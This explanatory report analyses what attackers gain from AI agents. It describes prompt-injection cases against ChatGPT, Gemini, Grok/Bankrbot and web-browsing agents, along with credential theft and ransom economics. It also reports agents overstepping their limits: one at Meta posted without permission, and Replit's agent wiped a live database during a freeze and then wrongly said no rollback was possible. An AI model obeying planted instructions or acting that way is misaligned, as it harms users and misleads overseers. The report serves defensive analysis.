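An incident at Meta in March 2026 shows that one trusted answer can lead to sensitive data being exposed. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted a reply without permission. Someone followed its advice, which gave unauthorised engineers access to large amounts of company and user data for over two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but said that "no user data was mishandled".

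Nobody attacked the agent or profited from the exposure, so this accident provides no figure for p, a or R. But it does show that bad text can cause serious harm when a person acts on it. The agent had a tool for posting, but an employee used their own access to Meta's systems to make the change that exposed the data. An agent with the same access could have made that change directly.

Suppose the shop's assistant can't issue refunds but writes a recommendation on each claim, which a clerk approves or rejects. If he approves 95% of false recommendations because he is busy and the assistant is usually right, V is $95 and the break-even success rate is 0.21%, almost the same as for an agent that pays refunds itself. If he checks each parcel in the courier's records and approves only 2% of the false ones, V falls to $2 and the break-even rate rises to 10%. If software reads the recommendation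 and pays automatically, a is 1.

A warning label is no substitute for a check. When Salvi and colleagues told participants that the chatbot would promote some books and marked those books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one, not significantly fewer than the 61.2% who did so without the warning. A useful check needs information the attacker couldn't have written, such as the courier's own record of the parcel. The shop can also measure how often the clerk approves false recommendations by slipping some into his queue.

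A defender can therefore give readers the time and information to check what the system writes, and use the measured value of a in her estimate. Otherwise, she should value the system as if it could act itself, with the permissions of whoever reads its output. For example, she should treat the shop's assistant as if it could pay refunds, because the clerk can, even if the assistant has no tools.

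## What an attacker gains by stealing data through an agent

If an online shop's AI assistant can read customer records and send messages, it can deliver the records directly to an attacker. The attacker's gain depends on what data the assistant can read, whether it can send that data to them, and what the data is worth to them or a buyer.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

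- The agent can read private data.
- The agent reads untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could have written.
- The agent can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

The shop's assistant meets all three conditions if it can look up customers' addresses, read product descriptions written by outside sellers, and send messages to those sellers. A dishonest seller can then get a customer's address by planting instructions in a product description.

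Removing any one condition stops the theft. If the assistant can't read customer records, it may still follow the seller's instructions, but it has no address to send him. If it reads only text that the shop's own staff wrote, the seller can't give it instructions. If it can't send anything the seller will see, it may look up the address, but the address never leaves the shop. In the expected gain, removing the untrusted content makes the success rate p zero, while removing the private data or the way to send it out makes the value per success V zero.

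This applies only to data theft. An assistant that can't send messages may still refund an order that doesn't qualify, and the seller can profit from the refund without seeing any private data.

Some of the ways data can leave an assistant are also easy to overlook. Willison lists requesting a web page, loading an image, and even showing the user a link to click. The assistant's reply is another way if the attacker is the person reading it. A dishonest customer can type his own instructions and read the answer, so an assistant that can open any customer's record meets all three conditions even without a messaging tool. The shop could prevent this theft by having its order database release only the logged-in customer's record.

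Researchers have found this combination in many products. Willison lists 14 cases between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. He adds three from the weeks before he wrote, including EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. This is probably the easiest condition to remove, because an email assistant has to read private mail and mail from strangers to be useful.

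A vendor can't do this for users who combine tools themselves. Willison's main concern is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources. One tool may read private files while another fetches web pages, and the danger arises when the same agent has both. A single tool can also be enough, as with GitHub's official MCP server, which could read private code and public issues, which anybody can file. It could also create pull requests (proposed changes to code), which can carry the private data out.

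Willison also distrusts products that claim to detect "95% of attacks". If that claim is true and every undetected attack works, a single attempt has a 5% chance of success. Sixty independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success, and a thief needs only one to copy a customer list.

### Demonstrations against ChatGPT and Gemini

OpenAI has let users connect ChatGPT to services such as Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes two ways that researchers at the security firm Radware found to steal data through these connections.

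In an attack called ShadowLeak, the attacker sent the victim an email containing instructions for ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. When the agent read the inbox, it followed the instructions, gathered private information from the victim's mail and sent it to the attacker as part of a request for a web page. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the victim's computer or company network couldn't detect it.

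In response, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and barred ChatGPT from altering web addresses before opening them. One of the researchers, Zvika Babo, then found a way to get data out without breaking the new rule. He reported this second attack, ZombieAgent, to OpenAI in September 2025. OpenAI fixed it in mid-December, and Radware published the details on 8 January 2026.

ZombieAgent also began with an email. The victim only had to ask ChatGPT to do something with Gmail, and the agent would read the attacker's message along with the rest of the inbox. It could then take information from emails, documents or other connected systems. Babo demonstrated versions with and without a click from the victim. He also showed that an attacker could keep access after the first theft and continue collecting the victim's conversations with ChatGPT. The attack could also spread to other people.

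Lasting access makes the attack more valuable because each new conversation may contain something the attacker doesn't already have, whereas he can gain from copying a mailbox only once. Suppose the shop's manager discusses prices with ChatGPT, and a rival would pay $20 for each week of those conversations. If nobody noticed for 12 weeks, roughly the time between Babo's report and OpenAI's fix, the attacker would collect $240 from one successful attack.

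The Gemini flaw, which the security firm Miggo disclosed in January 2026, let an attacker steal data without the agent contacting an outside server. As The Hacker News explains, the attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. The victim later asked Gemini, Google's assistant, an ordinary question, such as whether they had any meetings on Tuesday. To answer, Gemini read the calendar, including the invitation. It then summarised the victim's private meetings for a day, created a new event with the summary in its description, and gave the victim a harmless reply. Many companies' calendar settings let the attacker see the new event and read the summary. Google fixed the flaw after Miggo reported it.

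Here, permission to create an event in the user's own calendar also worked as permission to send a message. The security firm Praetorian found something similar when it got assistants to copy their system prompts into form fields. It warned that a model may be able to leak data through any field, log, database entry or file that it can write to. If the shop's assistant can add delivery notes to an order, it can pass a customer's details to anyone who reads the notes, including the courier, even if it has no messaging tool.

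Researchers carried out all of these attacks as demonstrations, and neither Infosecurity Magazine nor The Hacker News reports that criminals used them. The demonstrations show that the attacks could work on widely used products without the victims doing anything unusual, but, like those by Greshake and colleagues, they don't show how often the attacks succeed.

The attack may be profitable even if it rarely succeeds, because emails and invitations cost little to send. Suppose an attacker spends $200 on 10,000 emails and 1% of them get him a copy of a mailbox. Each mailbox costs him $2, so he profits if the average one is worth more than that. A summary of somebody's meetings might be worthless to a stranger but very valuable to a company negotiating with the victim's employer. A mailbox can also give the attacker access to other accounts. In Willison's example of an injection, an assistant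 forwards its user's password-reset emails to the attacker.

### Stealing credentials without fooling a model

An attacker who can steal the credentials an agent uses doesn't need to manipulate the agent. In October 2026 someone stole credentials on a large scale through LiteLLM, a gateway that many companies place between their software and their AI model providers. Such a gateway stores keys to the company's accounts with those providers.

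Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* describes how the attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM on PyPI, a public library of Python software, on 21 October. The malicious version stole credentials from the systems that installed it and, according to the first person to report the problem, copied the database tables where a gateway kept all of its suppliers' keys. LiteLLM investigated and concluded that the attacker wanted "upstream inference API tokens", which let their holder use AI models at somebody else's expense.

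The attacker got in through ordinary mistakes. Someone had put a master key in public code in May, and nobody had revoked it. One of the project's owners had an access token with broader permissions than it needed, and the developers had relaxed their checks on new releases that same week. No model read malicious instructions, so keeping untrusted content away from agents would not have protected the keys that companies lost.

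Amazon discovered a campaign with a similar aim that ran from 3 October to 5 November 2026. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that the attackers' own AI agents searched the internet for exposed AI applications, took their keys and checked that the keys worked. The attackers pooled the working keys and used them to pay for the model requests their agents needed to find more. Each theft therefore lowered C, the cost of the campaign, even if the attackers never sold the keys.

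The attackers also told their agents to grade each credential by whether it worked and what it gave access to, a rough way to estimate V. Amazon learned this because the agents sent records of their work to decoy systems that imitated popular AI services. The records named hundreds of targets, but Amazon cautioned that the attackers may not have broken into all of them.

A thief who steals the credential that the shop's assistant uses for the order database can read everything the assistant could, without having to get a request past the model or any filter around it. The shop should therefore treat that credential as at least as valuable as the data an attacker could get by manipulating the assistant.

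### Leaks at the model's provider

The shop's assistant also sends private data to other companies in normal use. Any address it looks up becomes part of the prompt, which goes to the company that runs the model. The prompt may pass through several other companies on the way.

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes an experiment to find out where such prompts end up. Between July and November 2026, HD Moore, chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, and his team sent nearly two million prompts to AI services. Each prompt contained a canary token, a piece of bait such as a fake password or a unique web address that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. If anyone uses the token, someone must have seen the text that contained it. Moore put each token in only one request to one provider, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*,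 so he could trace a used token back to that request.

He found signs that attackers had broken into at least three companies that host AI models. In the most serious case, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, thieves took a couple of hundred keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing service. They tried some of the keys within hours, then made tens of thousands of requests with them. UA.News adds that they checked whether the keys opened stored files or collections of other credentials, tried to switch on AI models, and created their own user accounts to keep their access.

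Some of the stolen secrets came from requests that a provider had rejected before any model ran, so the thieves can't have obtained those secrets by manipulating a model. Moore took this as a sign that the thieves were copying prompts at the point where they entered the provider's systems.

Resellers caused a separate set of leaks. Moore sent identical requests containing fake credentials to the same model through different resellers and watched which routes led to someone trying the credentials. Several resellers could read and keep customers' prompts with standard logging features, without breaking into anything. Moore concluded that some resellers had passed prompts to people who then tried the credentials.

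Moore also found that privacy settings often made no difference. Systems belonging to a Chinese AI laboratory opened the secret web addresses in more than half of the requests sent to its models from July to October. They did the same for about two-thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or "Zero Data Retention", a setting that is supposed to stop a provider from storing prompts and answers. The same happened with requests sent through some hosting companies in the United States that resold the laboratory's models. Moore wrote that a privacy setting binds only the first service that receives a request.

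An opened link is weaker evidence of theft than a used key, because software may open every link it finds in a prompt, while logging in to a stranger's AWS account is a deliberate act. But some of the links must have been stored for a long time. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes a link that someone in China opened 24 days after Moore's team had sent it, and that several other devices opened later. Another link turned up in a Chinese company's internal chat.

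OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' prompts to model providers, removed three providers after the study. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that OpenRouter also took 125 model connections off its Zero Data Retention list until they pass a check, some only as a precaution. OpenRouter says the breach didn't involve its own systems. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named the three providers.

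Thieves stole a couple of hundred keys from nearly two million prompts, or about one per 10,000 prompts. That rate can't be used as a value for p, because many of the prompts contained other kinds of bait and the risk depended heavily on which company handled them. The experiment also doesn't show that every provider leaks. Dragos thinks the thieves almost certainly copied real customers' prompts along with the fake ones.

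None of these leaks involved a hijacked agent. The shop could still lose addresses this way even if it removed all untrusted content from its assistant, so it should treat its providers as a second route to the same data, with its own success rate and level of effort for the attacker. An attacker who breaks into one provider can copy the prompts of all its customers, so he needs very little effort per shop. But he gets only what each shop has put into its prompts, not everything in its database.

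### What stolen data is worth

The shop's owner can estimate what its data would be worth to a thief in four steps.

1. List everything the agent can read. The list should come from the permissions attached to its credentials rather than from a description of its job, and it should include the agent's memory, past conversations and configuration files.
2. Separate the records that a thief could sell from the credentials that would let him into other systems.
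3. Find a recent published price for similar records. Completed sales are better evidence than advertised prices, which show only what sellers hope to get. The country, the age of the records and the details in each one should match as closely as possible.
4. Work out how many records a single success would give the attacker.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the assistant can read the records of all 5,000 of the shop's customers, and a buyer would pay $0.50 for each customer's records. The value of a successful theft, V, is then $2,500, but only the first time the attacker steals the records. If he can sell his copy to several buyers, V is the total they pay.

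If an attacker spends $200 to plant 1,000 messages, and each has an independent 1% chance of success, he is almost certain to get the list of records. His profit then depends mostly on the price of each record.

| Price per record | Prize | Break-even success rate | Gain if p is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $250 | 0.16% | $50 |
| $0.50 | $2,500 | 0.008% | $2,300 |
| $5.00 | $25,000 | 0.0008% | $24,800 |

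If records sell for less than $0.04 each, the whole list is worth less than the $200 the campaign costs, so the theft loses money at any success rate. Using an old price could therefore make a profitable theft look unprofitable, or the reverse.

The last column also depends on the attempts being independent. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 messages work and a 99% chance that none do. At $0.50 per record, the attacker's expected gain is 1% of $2,500 minus his $200 cost, which is a loss of $175. At $5 per record, he would still expect to make $50. An owner who doesn't know how far the attempts depend on one another should calculate the attacker's expected gain for both cases.

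The number of records per success can matter even more than the price. If the assistant can open only the record of the customer it is talking to, each success gives the attacker one record worth $0.50. He can repeat the attack on other customers, so his break-even success rate is $200 / (1,000 × $0.50), or 40%. That is the same rate as for the text generator that could only mislead customers, even though this assistant can read private data and send it out.

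Some buyers will pay more than the usual price. For example, a scammer who sends fake delivery notices can use a list of people waiting for parcels, because those people expect to hear from a courier. The attacker might also demand money from the shop to keep the list private. In that case V is the payment multiplied by the chance that the shop pays, plus anything he makes by selling the list anyway.

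The value of a stolen credential depends on what the thief can do with it, not on a price per record. In 2024, researchers at the security firm Permiso deliberately left an AWS key on the code-sharing site GitHub. Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) reports that within minutes someone was running a sexual role-play chat service with it. The thief charged subscribers, left the key's owner to pay for the AI model, and made more than 75,000 successful requests in two days.

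If each request would otherwise have cost the attacker one cent, an invented price, the key saved him about $750. If Permiso had revoked the key after an hour, he would have saved only about $16 at the same rate of use. The shop can also cancel a stolen key, but it can't change where its customers live, so stolen addresses keep much of their value after the shop discovers the theft.

Revoking a key limits V only if the shop acts before the thief has finished. The thieves in Moore's experiment tried some keys within hours and created their own accounts, which could have kept working after the owner cancelled the stolen key. A key may also open systems that hold far more than the agent can read. If the shop's assistant can read a key that authorises refunds, the owner should value that key by the refunds a thief could issue before anyone stopped him. Twenty-five refunds of $100 each would bring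 the thief as much as the entire customer list.

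## What an attacker gains by destroying data or using up resources

Deleting the online shop's order records would do the shop a lot of harm but would not by itself earn the attacker anything. People still destroy data, so they must expect to gain from something other than the data.

### Why attackers destroy data

An extortionist wants the owner to pay him to undo the damage, so he needs a way to restore the records. He has to encrypt them and keep the key, or copy them before deleting them. The shop's assistant would therefore need permission to rewrite or export records, as well as to delete them. The attacker must also reach someone who can approve a payment, convince them that he can return the data, and collect the money without revealing who he is.

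A saboteur works for someone who benefits from the damage, such as a rival shop or a hostile state. He doesn't have to contact the victim or reverse the damage, so he only needs permission to delete data. But the damage has to last long enough to matter. If the victim is a shop that restores its deleted orders within an hour, a rival gains few of its customers. A hired saboteur also has to prove to his client that he caused the damage.

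Protesters and publicity seekers need an audience, and may not need to cause any damage if they can show that they could have. *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), from Coveware by Veeam, a company that helps extortion victims respond, notes that lone attackers and small groups may want "clout" or to promote a political cause. Lone attackers and small groups accounted for 17% of the company's cases in the second quarter of 2026, up from 13% in the first, though many of them may have wanted only money.

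### The Amazon Q Developer extension

In July 2025 a hacker got instructions for wiping computers into an official release of an Amazon extension for Visual Studio Code, a program for writing software. The extension adds Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q Developer. Toulas (2025), in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*, reports that the extension had nearly one million installs and that the hacker added the code on 13 July.

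The hacker first needed permission to change the product. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the system that built the extension held a GitHub access token with inappropriate permissions. The hacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0.

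The attack also relied on the access that developers had already given the assistant on their own computers, so the hacker didn't need any developer's password. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in a Spanish cybersecurity institute's list of software flaws, explains that the added code ran when a developer launched the extension and was meant to call Q Developer's command-line tool. The assistant would then have been instructed to delete the developer's files. The instructions also covered cloud resources, which SC Media reports the assistant was to reach through the AWS command line.

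AWS found that the code had made no changes to any services or customer environments because a syntax error had prevented it from working. The company replaced the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

The hacker told 404 Media (*Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*) that they wanted to expose Amazon's AI "security theater". They also said they had deliberately made the wiper defective as a warning, to see whether Amazon would publicly admit to its bad security. This is consistent with AWS's account, but the only evidence that the defect was deliberate is the hacker's word.

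If the hacker was telling the truth, the value of the attack was the publicity, and the defective code was enough to get it. The journalist McLaughlin wrote that if the hacker was testing whether Amazon would own up, AWS failed the test. The same route would have appealed to a saboteur because a single change could reach many computers. But the nearly one million installs aren't a count of the people who received version 1.84.0, so they can't be used to estimate the possible damage.

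### The Replit deletion

That same month, a coding agent made by the software company Replit did delete a live database, although nobody had attacked it. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing the agent. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that it wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had put the project under a "code and action freeze", and the agent had been explicitly told not to proceed without human approval.

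The agent still had permission to change the live database despite the freeze and the instructions. An attacker who had hijacked the agent could have used that permission to do the same damage. The incident is evidence of how much an agent can destroy, but it involved no attacker, so it is not evidence that anyone would gain from causing such damage.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by having the company automatically separate developers' test databases from live ones and start work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. An attacker who hijacked an agent in that mode could make it write a bad plan, but someone would still have to carry the plan out.

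The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back to an earlier state, but he recovered the data himself. He told Fortune that he would challenge such a claim in future. According to NDTV, Masad said that Replit had backups and that users could restore them with one click. An extortionist could profit from the same kind of mistake, because an owner who wrongly believes her data is gone may pay to get it back.

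### How backups reduce the value of extortion

The value of a successful extortion attack is V = a × R, where a is the chance that the victim pays and R is the ransom. *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of victims by the security company Sophos, found that 48% of organisations whose data attackers had encrypted paid the ransom. Retailers were the least likely to pay, at 32%. Among victims with annual revenue under $50 million, the median payment was $50,000.

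Suppose an attacker buys access to the shop's network and uses it to plant instructions that the assistant will read. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* gives $439 as the average price of such access in the first half of 2026, down from $1,427. If the attacker's time is worth another $561, the campaign costs him $1,000. His one attempt has a 10% chance of making the assistant encrypt the order records. If the shop then pays a ransom, he receives $50,000. The 10% and the cost of his time are invented.

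Ransomware victims are much more likely to pay if the attackers have also compromised their backups. Sophos' *The Impact Of Compromised Backups On Ransomware Outcomes* (2024) found that 67% of these victims paid, compared with 36% of those whose backups were intact. In Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in the UK 2026* (2026), 18% of victims paid and got their data back. The table applies each of these rates to the shop.

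| Victims surveyed | Chance of payment (a) | Value per success (V) | Break-even success rate | Gain if p is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups compromised, 2024 | 67% | $33,500 | 3.0% | $2,350 |
| Backups intact, 2024 | 36% | $18,000 | 5.6% | $800 |
| UK victims, 2026 | 18% | $9,000 | 11% | −$100 |

The assistant is equally easy to fool in all three rows. Backups make the attack less profitable because fewer victims need to buy their data back.

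The British figures fit this explanation. The share of victims who used backups to recover their data rose from 39% to 78% in a year, while the share who paid fell from 54% to 18%. Coveware's *Patch management goes from hard to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) suggests that better backups probably contributed to a 7% fall in the median ransom in the first quarter of 2026. But backups may not explain the whole difference, because companies that protect them may be better prepared in other ways, and attackers who can reach them may be more skilled.

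The table may also understate the effect because it assumes the same ransom in every row. In the 2024 survey, victims with compromised backups paid almost twice as much as victims with intact backups. If intact backups halved the shop's ransom to $25,000, V in the second row would fall to $9,000 and the attacker would expect to lose $100.

A backup reduces the chance of payment only if the attacker can't destroy it and the owner knows it works. If the assistant's credential also lets it delete the backups, one successful attack could move the shop from the second row to the first. Sophos recommends testing backups regularly and keeping them offline or in a form nobody can alter. The shop could test its backups by restoring last night's orders to a spare system and timing how long it takes. If a ransom demand arrived, the manager would then know how long recovery would take without paying.

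V also depends on which ransom figure we use. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) puts the median payment in the second quarter of 2026 at $150,000 and the average at $1,880,612. Much of the gap comes from a few very large payments, notably by law firms whose confidential files a group called Silent Ransom had stolen. With 19% of victims paying, V is $28,500 if we use the median and about $357,000 if we use the average. The average is the right figure for an attacker's expected gain across all these victims, but a small shop should use payments by companies of its own size. Coveware's figures also come from its own cases rather than a representative sample.

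Backups don't help when the attacker has copied the shop's customer list and threatens to publish it. Coveware by Veeam found that 15% of victims paid when attackers had only stolen data. At that rate, a $50,000 demand is worth $7,500 on average to the shop's attacker. He would break even if about 13% of his attempts to steal data succeeded.

Victims have good reason to doubt that paying a thief to delete stolen data will help, because they can't check that every copy is gone, whereas they can test a decryption key immediately. When police took down the LockBit ransomware group in 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer data from Klue, a market intelligence company. Someone reportedly paid for its deletion, but a second criminal group had samples of the data and demanded more money. As more victims learn of such cases,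 extortionists who steal data can expect fewer of them to pay.

### Theft of computing power

An attacker who steals the key to the shop's account with its AI provider can use the model for his own work or sell access to others. Running up the shop's AI bill earns him nothing in itself, but he profits directly from the access, without needing a ransom, a sponsor or an audience.

In *LLMjacking*, Brucato (2024) describes an early case that the security firm Sysdig observed. Attackers stole cloud credentials from a system with a known software flaw, then tried to use Anthropic's Claude models at the owner's expense. Their tools could check whether credentials worked on ten AI services. Brucato also found signs that they were using a program that lets many people share a pool of accounts without seeing the keys, which suggested that they planned to sell access.

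He estimated the victim's worst-case bill from the limits on the account. It could process up to 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four regions, at an average price of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens:

500 × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

By October 2024, Sysdig (2024) had raised its estimate to more than $100,000 a day and reported that one victim had incurred $30,000 in charges in three hours. Models, prices and account limits have changed since then, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

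These figures also measure the victim's loss. A thief who resells access earns only what customers will pay, and in 2026 they can buy it very cheaply. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* reports that a reseller called CloseRouter advertised access to GLM, a model anyone can download, for $0.053 per million input tokens, about 5% of the official price of $1.12. At the same discount, the $46,080 of usage in Brucato's example would earn a thief about $2,200 a day. This is a rough estimate, since the discount on other models may be smaller and Help Net Security doesn't say whether CloseRouter sells stolen access.

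If the shop's account allows only $500 of usage a day, a thief who resells that usage at that discount makes about $24 a day until the shop revokes the key. One key is therefore hardly worth stealing by hand, but software can find, check and pool many.

A thief can also use the keys to attack other people. Help Net Security describes a hacking tool called MONST3R-AI, which the security firm Bitsight found while studying criminal forums. A buyer enters stolen keys, sets a spending limit and gives the tool a list of targets. The model then looks for weaknesses in those targets, and the owners of the keys are billed for it. For this buyer, V is what he would otherwise have spent on a model, which may be more than the resale price of the keys if legitimate providers would refuse his requests or ban him.

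An attacker who hijacks an agent with permission to start cloud servers may not need to steal an access key. He could have the agent start servers that mine cryptocurrency for him while its owner pays for them. Sysdig reported a mining operation in 2024 that launched more than 500 servers in 20 seconds, so an owner who relies on someone noticing the bill may find out much too late.

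## What an attacker gains by diverting payments and business decisions

Suppose the online shop lets an agent pay its suppliers. Every month the packaging company sends an invoice for $4,000, and the agent checks it against the deliveries and pays it. One month somebody posing as the packaging company emails to say that it has changed banks. The agent updates the account number and sends the $4,000 to the impostor. The boxes did arrive, the amount is right, and the agent has permission to pay invoices, so the account number is the only thing wrong with the payment.

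An attacker can divert a decision like this whenever an agent's ordinary work settles who gets money, goods or approval. He doesn't have to break into anything. He needs a way to put text in front of the agent, and a false statement can be enough, like the courier's note that wrongly reported a parcel lost. He might change any of four things:

| What changes | Example at the shop | What the attacker gets |
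|---|---|---|
| Payee | The agent pays an invoice into his account | The money he manages to keep |
| Price | The agent sells him a $300 coffee machine for $180 | The discount, or a profit on resale |
| Ranking | The agent orders his kettle for a customer | The profit on a sale he would not have made |
| Verdict | The agent approves his false claim | Whatever the approval lets him collect |

### How to value a changed decision

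The attacker's value per success depends on what he would have received without the attack and on whether anyone undoes the decision:

V = chance that the decision stands × (his gain from the changed decision − his gain from the decision the agent would otherwise have made)

Without the attack, the person who sent the false bank details would have received nothing. If the bank recovers such payments 60% of the time, V is 40% of $4,000, or $1,600. If he also has to give half of what he keeps to a money mule, V falls to $800.

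The same discount can be worth different amounts to different people. A customer who would have bought the coffee machine at full price gains $120 by getting it for $180. Someone who only wants to resell it, and can get $220 for it, gains $40.

Attackers who divert cryptocurrency avoid the bank, but they may still keep much less than they move. In May 2026, an attacker took about $200,000 in cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*, he posted a message on X that led Grok to write a public reply containing a transfer request addressed to Bankrbot. Bankrbot, an agent built to manage cryptocurrency wallets and make such transfers, treated the reply as an instruction and sent three billion DRB tokens to a wallet that had no right to them.

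Bankr's developer said that 80% of the money had since come back, and that the attacker might be allowed to keep the rest as an unofficial reward for finding the flaw. In that case he would keep about $40,000, so a V of $200,000 would be five times too high.

A thief may also be unable to sell what he receives at its listed price. In February 2026 an experimental trading agent built by the developer Nik Pash answered a joking request for money on X. It should have sent 52,439 tokens, but a technical error made it send its whole balance of more than 52 million. SMARTmania's *Šílená chyba umělé inteligence. Robot uvěřil vtipu a během sekundy rozdal miliony* values the transfer at about £185,000. The recipient quickly sold most of the tokens but received much less than that because there were too few buyers at the listed price.

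### Payments of a few dollars

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026), the security company Zscaler described two live campaigns against agents that browse the web. One used a fake documentation page for a Python software library. According to the page, agents needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, and could pay by card or by sending about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. An agent that was helping a programmer and had permission to pay could treat the fee as part of the job. After payment, the page would produce a fake key.

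To find out which models would pay, Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments. The company told the agent to help developers and choose which tools to use. It tested 26 models in a sealed environment with no real money, and set no spending limit in order to measure the maximum exposure. Four models paid: two of Meta's Llama models, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

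Four out of 26 is about 15%, but this is a share of models rather than of attempts. It would match the attacker's success rate only if each model handled the same number of visits and either always paid or never did. If the campaign costs $200, the attacker needs 67 payments of $3 to recover that. He needs about 450 visits from agents able to pay if 15% of them do, and about 6,700 if 1% do.

A small payment can suit an attacker better than a large one. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that he suspected the attackers deliberately chose amounts of $1 to $5. Such payments are unlikely to trigger a fraud alert or make the user suspicious, and they fall within the limits people usually set for agents.

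Suppose an agent can spend up to $5 without asking its owner. An attacker who requests $3 is paid automatically, but a request for $500 goes to the owner, who will probably question paying that much for a software library. If she approves one in 500 such requests, each is worth $1 on average, a third as much as a $3 request. The attacker would earn more from large requests only if she approved more than 0.6% of them. She is also more likely to dispute a $500 payment than a $3 one, because recovering $3 might not be worth her time.

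The attacker then has to collect many small payments. Zscaler traced him to ten GitHub repositories that linked to similar sites. SC Media reports that these sites asked for small payments, for example to settle a copyright dispute or download a market analysis. The fake documentation page also showed its payment options to human visitors. Targeting agents as well probably cost him little extra, so he could profit even if few agents paid.

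There is no evidence that any AI agents paid the attacker. His cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amount the page requested, and Zscaler thinks he may have used the wallet in earlier attacks. The wallet would not have recorded card payments, so those remain possible.

Attackers have also sought larger payments. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes live pages designed to make agents buy a subscription, donate, order $45 running shoes and send $5,000 through an online payment service. The running-shoe site is also on Zscaler's list of sites linked to the $3 campaign, so the two reports partly describe the same operation. A single $5,000 transfer would bring in as much as 1,667 payments of $3, but the agent's owner is much more likely to have required approval for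 it.

### Customers who ask for more than they are owed

A customer can also try to change a price or refund by messaging the agent directly. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* tested this in ten kinds of customer service, with 100 scripted messages from customers seeking refunds or other concessions they were not entitled to. Five models each received the company's instructions and the customer's message, and wrote one reply. Two AI judges scored every reply from 0 to 5 for how fully it gave the customer what he wanted, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a success.

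The success rate depended heavily on the kind of business. It was about 56% for airline support, 28% for a hotel front desk, between about 13% and 17% for the bank, the car dealer and the shopping hotline, and between 2% and 6% for the healthcare portal, the housing service and the second-hand marketplace. The rate also varied by model. After adjustment for the type of business and the judge, the benchmark's rates were 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2, 22.5% for GPT-5, 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-4o and 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1.

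The models in these tests had no tools, so a success means that a model wrote a favourable reply. No customer received any money, and a real payment system might have rejected the request. The judges, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were also among the models tested. Each conversation stopped after one reply, so the rates don't cover a customer who keeps arguing, or an agent that agrees at first and then checks the order.

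The customer's expected return depends heavily on the size of the prize. Suppose every favourable reply leads to a payment and each attempt takes $10 worth of his time. At the shop, with a 15% success rate and a V of $40, he can expect to receive $6, so he loses $4 on average after counting his time. At an airline, with a 56% success rate and a $400 ticket, he can expect to receive $224 for the same effort.

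He also takes a risk that someone who plants text on a web page can avoid. He normally has to log in and give an order number, so the shop knows who he is and can close his account or reclaim the money. His expected loss from being caught, L, should therefore be above zero, and he can't easily make 1,000 attempts.

### Getting an agent to choose a product

Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) so that an agent can buy things for a person but cannot change what she has approved. She signs three records, called mandates, stating what she wants, what is in her cart and what she will pay. Nobody can alter a mandate after she signs it, but the agent has to gather the products and fill the cart first.

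In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested whether a dishonest merchant could interfere at that earlier stage. They built a shopping system of four agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for basketball shoes for outdoor use. In ten trials with ordinary product descriptions, it never put an irrelevant product first. The researchers then added instructions to one product's description, and that product came first in all ten trials, with all the mandates still valid. In six of those trials, this clearly contradicted what the customer had asked for, such as her preferred brand.

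The researchers also tried to obtain other customers' data by typing requests to the agent. It exposed another account's data in two of ten trials and began to look for such data in three others.

Ten trials are too few to give a precise rate. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%, and two successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The test also used only one model and one shopping request.

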